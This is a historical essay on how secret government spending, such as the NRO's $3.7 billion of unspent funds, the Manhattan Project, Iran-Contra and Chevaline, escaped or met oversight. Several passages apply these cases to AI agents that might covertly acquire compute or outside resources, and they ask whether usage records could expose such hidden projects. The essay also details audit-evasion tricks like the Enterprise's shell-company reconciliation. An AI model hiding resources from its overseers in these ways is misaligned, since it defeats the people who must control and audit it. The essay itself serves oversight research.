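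A lawsuit under freedom of information law led the head of the CIA to release the first official total, $26.6 billion for 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*. Congress had already published budget figures for 1995 by mistake. Officials released the total for 1998 as well, then withheld the totals for later years. In 2007 Congress required publication of the national total every year, according to *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had also wanted a published total for each agency, but Congress did not require this. No law requires a figure for the military programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but the Defense Department releases one anyway.

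| Financial year | National programme ($ billion) | Military programme ($ billion) | Combined ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025, appropriated | 73.3 | 27.8 | 101.1 |
| 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |
| 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 131.9 |

The newest appropriated figure is $30.9 billion for the military intelligence programme in fiscal year 2026. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, published it on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The requests for 2027 are in ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

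### Would the figures help an enemy?

Officials who oppose disclosure worry mostly about changes from one year to the next. If spending jumps, an adversary learns that something new has begun and may work out what it is. The House intelligence committee argued in 1983 that intelligence systems are more fragile than weapons, because an enemy can sometimes defeat one just by knowing that it exists. A country that learns of a new satellite, for example, can move its missiles under cover when the satellite passes. Opponents also predicted that publishing a total would soon lead to further disclosures, because legislators would have to explain what it included and why it had changed, and those explanations would reveal the programmes.

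This last prediction has not come true. Nearly twenty years after the 2007 law, the government releases only the two programme totals and no figures for the 18 parts of the intelligence community, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* notes. The Defense Department concluded that releasing the 2026 military total put no classified activity at risk. This is fairly strong evidence that totals are safe to publish, because the department has good reason to be cautious.

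Publishing the details may still be unsafe. A satellite costing $500 million would be about half of one per cent of the combined budget for 2025, so nobody could pick it out, but it might be obvious in the budget of a small agency. Aurora attracted attention for years with little more than a name and some dollar amounts, although people drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Critics reply that secrecy removes the ordinary pressure on agencies to spend well. Senator William Proxmire argued that governments improve only when people criticise them, and that people can't criticise what they know nothing about. Critics also thought that Soviet officials had probably had a good idea of the budget total all along. Representative Dan Glickman, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, said in 1994 that if national security did not justify hiding the total, hiding it only kept it from American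 taxpayers.

Critics are right that the public loses oversight when spending is secret, and publishing only the total restores little of it. The military intelligence request for 2027 is $16.4 billion higher than the request for 2026, a rise of 49%. The Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* complains that taxpayers have no way to see what caused the increase. Taxpayers and foreign governments can both tell that something large has changed, but only an overseer with access to the classified accounts can compare the figure with contracts and deliveries.

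### Secret from the public, or hidden from overseers?

A programme can therefore be completely secret from the public and still have proper oversight. The Air Force pass-through misleads the public, but the Senate committee knew how large it was and openly objected. An AI company could similarly show an auditor all of its agents' compute records while keeping them from competitors.

The US National Security Act requires the president to keep the congressional intelligence committees fully and currently informed, and section 504 allows agencies to spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorised it. Giving the committees false figures, or none, is therefore legally different from refusing to give figures to a journalist. In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, for example, White House staff hid their funding of Nicaraguan rebels from these committees.

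Many cases fall somewhere between. During the Second World War, a few congressional leaders knew that they were paying for an atomic bomb, while most of their colleagues voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Approval can also be so broad that it barely limits the agencies. Congress passed no intelligence authorisation act for the 2006 financial year. The Congressional Research Service found that a single paragraph in the defence appropriations act took its place by declaring the money "specifically authorized". That satisfied section 504 but gave the agencies much less guidance about what the money was for.

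Overseers may also have the right to see the accounts and still not understand them. The "base" category hid most national intelligence spending from its readers without anyone having to refuse a request or falsify a number. It also helped the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, build up large reserves that its supervisors did not notice.

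## How did billions of dollars build up unseen at the National Reconnaissance Office?

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has run America's spy satellites since 1961, but the government did not admit it existed until 1992. For most of those years it was a group of separate offices. The Air Force ran Program A, the CIA Program B and the Navy Program C. The director had a suite in the Pentagon, while the offices and their contractors worked in other parts of the country. Clayton Laurie explains in *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (2001), a history published by the NRO, that this arrangement came about mostly by chance. It helped security and let managers build satellites quickly with little paperwork. But the offices sometimes competed to build similar systems, and each kept its own accounts.

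By 1995 those accounts held a total of about $3.7 billion in unspent money, and the NRO's leaders did not know it. Senators learned of the money only after a dispute over a building.

### A headquarters under another name

Around 1989 the NRO began planning to bring its scattered staff together. In November 1990 it bought about 68 acres in Chantilly, Virginia, for $4 million, and construction started the next year. Because the NRO was still secret, the aerospace company Rockwell International built the complex under its own name. Even local officials heard it was for Rockwell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund*.

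The NRO wrote to the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee about the move in September 1990, and Congress approved the plan and funded part of the building. But the NRO never requested the full cost in one place. It spread the cost over several years of its "base" budget, a barely described category that hid most national intelligence spending from people reading the budget.

Secrecy did not require this, since the CIA had listed an extension to its own headquarters as a separate project in the classified budget of the 1980s, and the National Security Agency had done the same with its new buildings. Both facts came out at a public hearing on 10 August 1994, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995) records in full.

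The transcript also shows how senators could receive several accurate-looking figures and still not know the full cost. In November 1992 the NRO briefed the committee's staff on a plan to move $22 million to the project. The staff learned that the complex would have four towers and about 1.06 million square feet of space, at $175 per square foot for everything except taxes, utilities, furniture and office supplies. Nobody gave them a total, but multiplying the area by the rate gives about $186 million. In the spring of 1994 the committee's auditors, who were surveying the buildings of all the intelligence agencies, asked for the full cost and received a chart showing $347 million.

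Part of the gap arose because the later estimates included furniture and computers. The NRO also had trouble producing a total. Senator Howard Metzenbaum said that it had never budgeted for the headquarters separately, and so "had never even told themselves how much they were spending". By the week of the hearing, the price had dropped to $310 million. Senator Dennis DeConcini, the committee's chairman, said he looked forward to hearing where the $37 million had gone and whether the NRO could find another $50 million.

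James Woolsey, then Director of Central Intelligence, was responsible for the whole intelligence budget. He testified that he had known about the building since early in his tenure but had learned its cost only very recently. He left such details to the NRO and tended to look at individual projects when they were in trouble. That is a sensible way to supervise a dozen agencies, but a director who works this way won't notice a project that is on schedule but twice as big as it should be.

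The NRO planned a spacious complex, with 133 square feet per person against a government standard of 125. The committee's auditors found that half the offices were for one person, and that these averaged 165 square feet. In the summer of 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the NRO increased the number of towers from three to four.

### Had the NRO hidden it?

Jeffrey Harris, the NRO's director, denied that anyone had intentionally hidden information about the project. He pointed to four years of letters between the agency and Congress, and said that the NRO had always reported infrastructure in its base budget. He had some support from the senators. John Warner, the committee's vice chairman, had reviewed the budget submissions since 1990 and told the hearing that reports of Congress knowing nothing were untrue. DeConcini admitted that the committee should have asked more questions.

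The House intelligence committee did not join in the accusations. According to Laurie, its members thought the NRO had met its obligations to Congress, though perhaps in less detail than some senators wanted. One said the critics needed to do their homework. Laurie suspects that politics or old personal quarrels lay behind some of the criticism. The NRO later published its own account of the affair, *Westfields*, subtitled "Separating Facts from Flamboyant Headlines".

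But the Senate's auditors concluded that the committee had never received the full cost, and a joint review by the Defense Department and the Director of Central Intelligence agreed. Congress had also asked for more than it got. A 1991 report accompanying the intelligence budget required the NRO to get approval before buying land or buildings. The equivalent report for 1994 told agencies to explain their entire request, not just what had changed since the previous year. The NRO's next request still included the headquarters in the base, the part of the budget carried over from the previous year.

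This evidence suggests that the NRO disclosed the building but not its cost. The senators who had seen references to it every year could not have decided whether it was worth $347 million, because no document presented this as a decision for them to make. Metzenbaum thought that if the NRO had presented the headquarters separately, they would have approved a smaller one.

The Senate suspended $50 million of the construction money, called for work to stop until the NRO followed normal Defense Department procedures, and capped the total at $310 million. Congress then made a rule for all the intelligence agencies that it would authorise construction projects costing more than $750,000, about 1/400 of the cost of the NRO's headquarters, only if the president's budget listed them separately.

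### Where the spare money came from

Questions about the building led investigators to examine the rest of the NRO's finances. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1995 that some congressional staff believed the NRO had paid for part of the complex with money left over from other things. One Senate aide called what they had found a "pot of gold".

The leftover money was carry-forward. In a House debate on 22 May 1996, Representative Norm Dicks explained how it arose (Congressional Record). Congress paid for spy satellites in yearly instalments, whereas it approves the whole price of an aircraft carrier at the start, so everyone expects a carrier to have a large unspent balance for years. Appropriators had once worried that satellite work would stop if a new budget passed late, so they let the programmes keep some money in hand. Dicks added that this also spared managers the usual rush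 to spend everything before the year ends.

Unspent money began to build up when satellites fell behind schedule. Suppose Congress grants an office $300 million a year, but a contractor running late bills it for only $200 million. The office keeps the other $100 million for the bills it still expects. If it keeps basing its requests on the original schedule and the bills stay at $200 million a year, after five years it holds $500 million, all of it for purposes Congress approved.

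Besides delays, money built up because some satellites lasted longer than expected and their replacements could wait. Laurie adds that the offices had overestimated some costs, cancelled some programmes and set aside money for problems that never happened.

This would have mattered little if somebody had been adding up the balances, but between 1991 and 1995 the offices did not routinely tell the comptroller at NRO headquarters how much they had carried forward or paid out. In 1992 the NRO had abolished the three old programmes and reorganised its staff by function, into groups for imaging, signals intelligence and communications, but it kept the separate accounting systems.

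Dicks said that between seven and twelve programmes had unspent balances. If they had shared $3.7 billion evenly, each would have held between about $310 million and $530 million. The eight balances in the table below are invented.

| Programme | Unspent ($ million) | Explanation its manager could give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | A launch has slipped by a year |
| 2 | 550 | The old satellite still works, so its replacement can wait |
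| 3 | 500 | The contractor is late and has not sent its bills |
| 4 | 500 | Congress may pass the next budget late |
| 5 | 450 | The original cost estimate was too high |
| 6 | 400 | The reserve for technical problems is still intact |
| 7 | 350 | Headquarters has cancelled part of the design |
| 8 | 350 | Two large payments fall due next year |
| Total | 3,700 | Nobody has asked for one |

An official who knew only about programme 3 would have little reason to worry, because half a billion dollars is not an unusual amount to hold for a late satellite that costs more than a billion. The ledgers might also be accurate, in which case an auditor who reconciled each one with the contractors' invoices would find no residual. The NRO had nobody who received all the ledgers and added them together.

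The combined reserve can also be too large even when each programme's reserve is prudent. Each manager needs a reserve in case something goes wrong, but things are unlikely to go wrong in all eight programmes in the same year, so one shared reserve could be much smaller than eight separate ones. An AI company could easily make the same mistake with GPU-hours. If each team reserves extra chips for experiments that keep getting delayed, the company may have a lot of idle compute that no manager has ever added up, and an agent with access to several teams' systems might be the first to notice it.

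### A total that kept rising

In September 1995 newspapers put the unspent money at more than $1 billion, though sources' estimates ranged from less than $1 billion to $1.7 billion, the figure Laurie gives for the first survey. In January 1996 the Defense Department took $820 million from the NRO to pay for operations in Bosnia, and the size of the withdrawal made the Senate committee wonder how much more there was, according to Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected*. By May the NRO's new finance chief had reviewed all the accounts and put the total at about $4 billion, which Laurie gives more exactly as $3.7 billion. Bernie Sanders, then Vermont's only member of the House, said his whole state spent $1.5 billion a year.

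Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, was unimpressed by the reforms. He said Congress had just limited the NRO to one month's worth of carry-forward, and the surplus had then doubled. Dicks replied that the limit applied to the new budget. The extra $2 billion had already been in the accounts, and the finance chief had only counted it. Improving a set of records will probably make behaviour appear to get worse for a while, because existing problems are being counted for the first time.

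### Was anybody hiding the money?

Investigators did not find a slush fund, although newspapers and members of Congress had called the money one. John Deutch, Woolsey's successor, held an inquiry that found nothing illegal. Senator Bob Kerrey, the vice chairman of the Senate committee by 1996, said that the NRO had not lost or misspent any of the money, and Dicks told the House that he knew of no waste, fraud or abuse. According to Aviation Week's *NRO Lost Track Of $4 Billion*, a senior official said that the agency had not known the money was there.

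Frank suspected that the surplus came more from cleverness than from bad bookkeeping. He argued that Congress had given the NRO every reason to build up another one, because the government had used the money for other programmes and for defence, and almost none of it to reduce the deficit. Larry Combest, the chairman of the House intelligence committee, conceded the point about the deficit.

The claim of ignorance is believable for senior officials, who had no report showing the total and had a great deal to lose once it came out. It is less convincing for the programme offices. Each could see its own balance, and a manager with spare money had no reason to tell a headquarters that might take it away. The $3.7 billion could go unnoticed without anyone lying, as long as the seven or more offices answered only the questions they were asked.

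The Senate committee pointed out that while the unspent money stayed in the NRO's accounts, no other agency could use it and the government could not use it to pay down debt. Congress had also been voting new money each year for an agency that already had plenty. In the spring of 1995, the Director of Central Intelligence, the defence secretary and four congressional committees all had some right to see the figures, but none of them knew the total.

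### What the inspectors found

The *Joint Inspection of the National Reconnaissance Office* (1996), by the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the CIA, helps explain how the money went unnoticed, although it leaves the carry-forward itself to a separate audit that Congress had ordered. During the inspection, which ran from October to December 1995, the inspectors interviewed staff at every level and received written survey responses from about 650 employees. They wrote that the phrase "it's the mission that's important" captured the agency's ethos. They concluded that the NRO was very good at overseeing the development of satellites, but that its senior officials were lax about almost everything that supported the work.

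The NRO had no programme for tracking its property, so it could not have done the periodic count of assets that GAO expects of federal managers. It also used three different contracting systems. Its charter did not properly define the responsibilities of the defence secretary, the Director of Central Intelligence or the NRO's own director, which made it easy for each to assume that another was watching.

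The inspectors found that the NRO's former inspector general had not provided effective oversight, had not made full use of the available staff and had not consistently checked whether managers acted on audit recommendations. The NRO was proud of its lack of paperwork, and its former director had doubted that the inspector general could oversee the agency without burdening it with procedures.

### Repairing the accounts

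Besides the $820 million for Bosnia, Congress removed $1.2 billion from the NRO's budget to account for money carried forward in earlier years. The two withdrawals together came to more than half the surplus. The NRO's director and deputy director lost their jobs in February 1996 (Lewthwaite, *Congress Investigates Secrets Of National Spy Satellite Office*). In April, President Clinton told Congress that an accompanying report described steps to improve the NRO's financial management and reduce its balances (*Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on the Intelligence Community Budget*, 1996).

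The new director, Keith Hall, and his deputy, David Kier, had worked closely with Congress before. Under them the NRO set up a single centre to manage contracts, introduced regular reviews by senior managers and moved the whole agency to one financial system. It also standardised its budget and accounting terms. Shared terms matter because a comptroller can't safely add two offices' balances if one counts money as spent when it signs a contract and the other when it pays the bill.

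Laurie writes that by 1999 other departments were copying the NRO's methods. Hall himself, though, worried that the reforms' tight budgets had made the agency too cautious about new technology. Kerrey, who in 1994 had praised the decision to make the headquarters public, co-chaired a national commission that in November 2000 recommended a small new office for satellites within the NRO. The office would be completely secret and exempt from many of the government's funding rules for procurement, much as the whole agency had been in the 1960s.

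### The audits since then

Outside auditors have since provided better evidence on whether the NRO has reformed than an NRO publication can. The US Code (2020) requires the main intelligence agencies to have a full financial audit every year, beginning with the 2014 financial year. Four agencies carried out audits that year, and only the NRO passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The auditors could not validate the accounts of the CIA, the National Security Agency or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

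An agency can evidently keep its work secret and its books in order at the same time. In November 2025 the NRO announced its 17th consecutive clean audit opinion, for the 2025 financial year (*NRO Attains 17th Consecutive Clean Audit*, 2025). Its auditor, Kearney & Company, had objected when federal accounting rules began to allow altered figures in public accounts. The Pentagon as a whole has never passed an audit, and in November 2026 it failed for the ninth year running (The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, 2026).

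Auditors who give a clean opinion have examined only a sample of transactions, as the Congressional Research Service explains. They also judge whether the accounts are accurate, not whether the amounts make sense. If the NRO had correctly reported $3.7 billion of unspent money in 1995, an auditor could have approved the figure, and a legislator would still have had to read it and ask why the agency needed so much.

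## What exposed other secret programmes?

Anyone with access to all of the NRO's ledgers could have found its unspent money by adding up the balances. This would not have worked in most other well-known cases of secret spending, because the money was listed under a vague heading or held in a foreign bank. In one case the totals were already public.

### The senator who stopped asking

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 for about $2 billion. The Army paid for it out of large wartime appropriations with titles like "Expediting Production", from which members of Congress could learn almost nothing. The factories were harder to disguise. At Hanford, in Washington State, the Army took over several hundred square miles of land and brought in tens of thousands of workers to build a plant, but would not say what the plant was for.

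Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that looked for waste in war contracts. A Senate resolution of early 1941 allowed it to subpoena testimony and records, as the wartime official Tolan recalled in the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. In 1943 the committee's staff asked the War Department about Hanford. On 17 June Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret project known to only a handful of people. Truman replied that he needed to hear nothing more, and the committee dropped the matter.

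Stimson was telling the truth, and Truman had good reason to trust him in the middle of a war. But a secretary trying to hide a badly run factory could have made the same call. Truman could not have checked the story with senior colleagues, because congressional leaders did not learn about the bomb until February 1944. When complaints about waste at Hanford continued, he asked again in March 1944, and Stimson refused. Truman learned what the money had bought in April 1945, after becoming president. The public learned in August, when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

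Other legislators noticed the buildings too. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), recorded in 1965, Groves, who ran the project, recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The congressman was threatening to reveal the site to the Senate.

Truman's committee had a good clue and the legal power to follow it up. But it had nobody whom Stimson would allow to see the plant and report back, without describing the bomb, on whether the Army was spending the money sensibly.

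### Money that never came from Congress

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other intelligence agencies from giving military support to the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing government of Nicaragua. President Ronald Reagan's staff looked for money that Congress did not control. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, helped raise money from wealthy Americans and recruited Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, to help the contras buy weapons.

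North later testified that William Casey, the CIA's director, had wanted an organisation that was "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies". Casey had died by then and could not confirm it. The testimony appears in *The Flow of Funds*, a chapter of the final report by the Independent Counsel, the prosecutor who investigated the affair. Another chapter, *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, reports that more than $47.6 million flowed into the Swiss bank accounts of a group of companies run by Secord and his business partner, Albert Hakim. Secord later called the group "the Enterprise".

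Most of it came from selling American missiles to Iran, which the administration hoped would help to free American hostages in Lebanon. The Defense Department sold the missiles to the CIA at cost, and Secord, acting as the CIA's agent, sold them on at a higher price. In February 1986 the Enterprise received $10 million for 1,000 anti-tank missiles:

$10.0 million received − $3.7 million paid to the CIA − $0.7 million for transport = $5.6 million left over

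A Pentagon auditor would have found 1,000 missiles missing from the stores and a payment for each at the agreed price of $3,700, so the accounts would have reconciled. The $5.6 million from the sale belonged to the United States, because Secord was selling government property on its behalf, but no government ledger recorded it. North had told the Pentagon and the CIA that Secord would receive $6,000 per missile, when the real price was $10,000. In 1986 the Enterprise took in $30.3 million for government weapons, paid the government $12.2 million, spent about $2.1 million on expenses and kept about $16 million.

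Even a perfect audit of the money Congress appropriated would therefore have missed the Saudi gifts and the missile profits. Similarly, a company's own ledger doesn't record resources an AI agent gets from outside the company.

The partners had also prepared for someone to check their books. They bought many of the contras' weapons from a Portuguese dealer called Defex and resold them at a large mark-up. In July 1985 their Swiss money manager, Willard Zucker, created a Liberian company called Defex S.A. and opened a bank account for it to receive the profits. Zucker explained in a memo that if anyone asked whether the Enterprise had spent all the money it received, the Enterprise could show payments that roughly matched its receipts. More than $3 million went through the account in about a year. Anyone who reconciled the Enterprise's receipts with its payments would have found almost no residual,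 and could have uncovered the trick only by asking the real Defex how much it had received.

### How Iran-Contra came out

The Village Voice's *Iran-Contra* notes that newspapers and television reported American backing for the contra rebels from at least 1984. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, some reports named North by August 1985, and Representative Michael Barnes wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, to ask whether they were true. McFarlane's staff found memos by North suggesting they were, but McFarlane kept the memos from Congress and denied the reports in a series of letters.

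In 1986 Representative Ron Coleman proposed a resolution directing the president to hand over documents about these contacts. North met 11 members of the House intelligence committee on 6 August and assured them that he had not broken the law. They believed him, and the resolution died. This was the second time Congress had accepted the word of the people it was asking about, a year after it got its clue.

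Iranian officials were quicker to compare the figures because they were overpaying. In June 1986 they obtained a Defense Department price list and found they had paid up to six times the list price for missiles and parts. Some of the difference had gone to their own middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, but North had already multiplied the true cost of the parts by 3.7. The Iranians complained to a retired CIA officer working on the sales. By August another CIA officer, Charles Allen, suspected that the extra money was going to the contras and warned his superiors. His warning reached Casey by early October, but the CIA did not pass it to Congress.

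On 5 October Nicaraguan troops shot down one of the Enterprise's cargo planes. One American, Eugene Hasenfus, survived and told his captors that he worked for the CIA. The wreckage contained scores of documents that connected the flight to a State Department aid office and to Americans at an air base in El Salvador. Within days North began destroying the ledgers that showed his payments to the contras. Officials correctly denied that Hasenfus worked for the CIA, but also falsely claimed not to know who was behind the flights. Congress still released $100 million for the contras on 17 October.

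A Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales to Iran on 3 November 1986. Justice Department lawyers then found an April memo in which North described using the Iranian money for the contras, and Attorney General Edwin Meese made it public on 25 November. Lawrence Walsh, the prosecutor, dates the exposure of both operations to October and November of that year in *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (1993).

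Financial records became important only at this stage. A presidential commission found $22.8 million that it could not account for, but could not prove that any of it had reached the contras (Los Angeles Times, *The Tower Commission Report*, 1987). The Independent Counsel obtained the Enterprise's Swiss records and gave Zucker immunity in return for his testimony. The Enterprise had mixed its money together, so investigators could not follow a particular dollar from Iran to Nicaragua and used subtraction instead. After the first direct sale to Iran, the Enterprise spent at least $6.7 million on the contras but received only $3.1 million meant for them, so at least $3.6 million must have come from the missile sales. Investigators thought the real figure was probably at least $1.1 million higher, but could not have proved it at trial.

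Hakim gave Congress a set of accounts that left out the payments to himself, Secord and a third partner. Zucker's former assistant, Roland Farina, had marked the original receipts with codes for each partner's profit account, and investigators used these codes to reconstruct the payments. They still could not establish what Secord and Hakim had done with about $1.5 million in cash.

### A missile upgrade under a general heading

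Britain's Chevaline programme used appropriated money from the start. It modified Polaris submarine missiles to get their warheads past the Soviet defences around Moscow. The government funded it in 1974, but Parliament learned the cost only on 24 January 1980, when Francis Pym, the defence secretary in a new Conservative government, put it at about £1,000 million.

Parliament had been approving this money for years without knowing it. In Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, a minister explains that the spending fell under Vote 2 of the Supply Estimates, the published requests for money on which Parliament votes. The total for Vote 2 could be accurate without revealing that it included a new nuclear weapons programme. The government chose to announce the figure almost six years after the main funding decision and, as far as the parliamentary answers show, no auditor forced it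 to.

In Hansard (1982), Viscount Trenchard, answering for the government, gives the original estimate as £240 million at 1974 prices and blames inflation for part of the increase. By the autumn of 1980, British retail prices had reached about two and a half times their 1974 level, which would have raised £240 million to roughly £600 million. That leaves about £400 million that inflation can't explain. Trenchard adds that costs at the frontiers of technology are always hard to estimate, which is fair, but that difficulty is also why legislators want to see such estimates every year.

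Lord Jenkins of Putney asked Trenchard when Parliament had first heard about the spending. Trenchard didn't have the date and promised to write. Jenkins complained that the government had committed the country to the project before either House could discuss it, and worried that the same would happen with Trident, which was to replace Polaris.

Announcing the total did not give Parliament much control. Hansard (1980) records that a week after his statement, Pym refused to give the programme's yearly costs because they would indicate its timetable. Without them, nobody outside the government could see when the cost had started to climb. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, received an estimate in 1981. Ministers later revised it only slightly, to about £1,030 million, according to Hansard. By then, development was nearly complete and spending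 had passed its peak, so the committee could criticise the programme, but stopping it would no longer save much.

In its report on the Ministry of Defence's accounts for 2024–25, the committee was still complaining that Parliament was not getting enough transparency about nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion, or 18% of the defence budget, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*.

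### An auditor and a newspaper in South Africa

In March 1974 South Africa created a Special Defence Account for secret military spending. The Department of Information drew money from this account while running a covert campaign to improve the apartheid government's image. The campaign cost an estimated R65 million to R85 million over five years, when a rand was worth slightly more than a US dollar. The department used front companies and secretly paid for a new English-language newspaper, *The Citizen*, while the minister, Connie Mulder, assured Parliament that the government had given the paper no money.

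P. W. Botha was defence minister for most of this period and became prime minister in September 1978. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1978) records his statement that he had objected from the beginning to another department's money passing through his account. He demanded proof that the department had used it as intended, and eventually received a certificate. He still objected, but he said he learned the scope of the projects only gradually, after the end of September 1978.

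Botha credited the Auditor-General, Gerald Barrie, with the discovery. In late 1976 Barrie began asking the department about payments that ignored the rules on competitive tenders and the Treasury's instructions. He had once run the department himself, which probably helped him recognise payments that looked odd.

South African History Online's *Information scandal* gives more of the credit to Mervyn Rees and Chris Day, two *Rand Daily Mail* reporters who had an anonymous source. More sources came forward after they published. During Botha's speech, an opposition member shouted that the credit belonged to the opposition. Although Botha had a motive to prefer the account in which the state discovered the problem itself, the dates support him on the narrow question of who noticed first. The auditor raised queries in 1976, and Time's *A Watergate for Pretoria* dates the newspaper story to the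 middle of 1978.

Barrie took his findings to the prime minister, John Vorster, who told him to continue. Vorster also ordered a separate inquiry into the secret accounts, and it reported no irregularities. A later inquiry concluded that Vorster had known about the newspaper and helped cover it up, so the auditor had been reporting to one of the people involved. In November 1978 Judge Anton Mostert, who was investigating breaches of currency rules, published his evidence even though Botha had urged him to wait. Mulder left the government that month, and Vorster, who had become state president, resigned in June 1979.

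Barrie had no authority to audit the secret projects directly, so he seems to have reached them through the department's ordinary paperwork. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (TRC) found that, until the scandal, a minister could simply certify that secret money had been spent as intended. A hidden programme still has to pay printers, landlords and airlines, and staff used to secrecy may stop following the normal rules even where an auditor can see what they do.

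Officials then searched for what the money had bought and found 138 projects. Through its fronts, the state had acquired 11 flats, four houses and shares in 49 companies, among other property. It sold a flat in Cannes for $500,000. Botha told Parliament that *The Citizen* had cost about R19 million, but the judicial commission whose report he was presenting put the cost at almost R32 million, according to The Press' *Mulder incompetent, negligent, says judge* (1978). A gap that large, on the most heavily investigated of the 138 projects, suggests that the department's records were poor.

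Parliament then required the Auditor-General to audit all secret services, but ministers could limit what he examined. For three financial years the most sensitive parts of the Special Defence Account had no external audit. In 1981 the Auditor-General agreed to appoint a retired general who would sign the audit certificate for him without telling him what the projects were. This arrangement was probably unlawful.

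Under a 1986 agreement, selected auditors could read the financial files on the most sensitive projects but not the operational ones. They later gained access to most of the operational files, but the managing director of the Civil Cooperation Bureau, a military unit that carried out assassinations, always refused to let them see its files. An auditor who saw only the Bureau's financial files might have found a correct, properly signed payment without learning that it was for a murder.

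### Two trillion dollars in public view

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States paid for its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq mostly outside the normal defence budget. In *The Ghost Budget*, Linda Bilmes (2025) counts more than $2 trillion in direct appropriations for the wars between 2001 and 2021. Congress labelled all but two of these appropriations either "emergency" or "Overseas Contingency Operations". It voted on the money in public, and anyone could look up the amounts.

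The labels mattered because they exempted the money from the usual review. Emergency spending is supposed to be sudden, unforeseen and temporary, but there is no procedure for checking that it is. In 2009, eight years into the war in Afghanistan, the United States had more than 187,000 troops in Afghanistan and Iraq and was still funding them through emergency spending. In previous long wars, Congress had waited only a year or two before moving the cost into the regular budget, where it had to compete with other military spending.

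Bilmes measures the loss of scrutiny by counting pages and hearings. The Pentagon's 209-page volume of budget estimates for 2010 had no pages about the war, which was taking almost a quarter of the military budget. In the Senate subcommittee that funds defence, war costs came up in 42 of 53 relevant hearings during the Vietnam War, but in 5 of 29 between 2001 and 2018.

These measures are rough. The page counts come from a single annual publication, and senators may have discussed Vietnam more because the government was raising taxes and conscripting soldiers for the war, which Bilmes considers part of the explanation. It is harder to know whether a normal budget process would have made the wars shorter or cheaper, as she suggests.

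But without more detail, experts could not explain the totals. Eight years into the wars, the Congressional Research Service found that troop numbers, the pace of operations and the use of equipment together did not account for the growth in costs. This was an unexplained residual in the sense used for AI agents, but it was in a public report, and Congress kept approving the money.

Some war funds went to other purposes, such as the more than $25 billion the Pentagon spent on a military build-up in Europe after Russia seized Crimea. When Senator James Webb asked the State Department for a list of contracts under a $32 billion programme to rebuild Iraq, it still could not produce one months later. Estimates of the wars' total cost range from $1.8 trillion to more than $8 trillion. Bilmes allows that the government may not have intended to hide anything.

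### How often did accounts give the first clue?

| Programme | Source of money | Sum | How long hidden | First clue | What overseers did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Broad Army appropriations | About $2 billion | About 3 years | Large war plants | Stopped asking at Stimson's request |
| Iran-Contra | Foreign and private gifts, profits on arms sales | $47.6 million into Swiss accounts | About 2 years | Press reports | Questioned the officials involved and believed them |
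| Chevaline | A general heading in the published estimates | About £1,000 million | Almost 6 years | The government's announcement | Examined it when most of the money had gone |
| Information scandal | Secret defence account | R65–85 million | Over 2 years from the auditor, over 4 from the public | The auditor's queries | Investigated, with interference |
| US wars after 2001 | Emergency and contingency appropriations | More than $2 trillion | Totals never hidden | None needed | Kept approving the money |

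Accounts gave the first clue in one of five cases. Adding the NRO, where a dispute over a headquarters led investigators to the unspent billions, makes that one of six, while buildings gave the first clue in two. A press leak came first in the Iran-Contra affair. The plane crash came later but did more damage, because officials could not deny that the wreckage existed.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Iranians discovered the mark-up by comparing what they had paid with a price list, which is a form of reconciliation, and Allen became suspicious partly because of the prices. Iran-Contra might count as a success for accounts if the contra story was already common knowledge and the missing money was the real secret. In South Africa, the newspapers may have done more than the auditor to make the government act. With only five or six cases, reclassifying one changes the result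 a lot.

The last column of the table is less encouraging than the count. Truman's committee had its clue two years before Hiroshima, and Barnes had his more than a year before the plane crashed. Both questioned the officials in charge and accepted their answers. Barrie got further, perhaps because he could question individual payments without needing to know what the secret was. Truman and Barnes already had clues, so better detection would have helped them very little.

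An AI agent's project would also leave fewer physical clues. It would not need a factory in the desert or a cargo plane, and it could run on chips that the agent's company already owned, in a building that everyone knew about. Usage records would then have to reveal what buildings and accidents revealed in these cases, and there is only modest historical evidence that they can.

### The programmes missing from the table

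The table includes only secret programmes that eventually became public, and nobody can list the ones that stayed secret. We therefore can't conclude from it that accounts expose one secret programme in five. Statisticians call this kind of distortion, caused by how cases enter a sample, a selection effect.

Suppose five of 100 hidden programmes become public, one of them through an auditor. Auditors may also have caught 30 others early and shut them down without publicity, leaving 65 hidden, or they may have caught no others, leaving 95 hidden.

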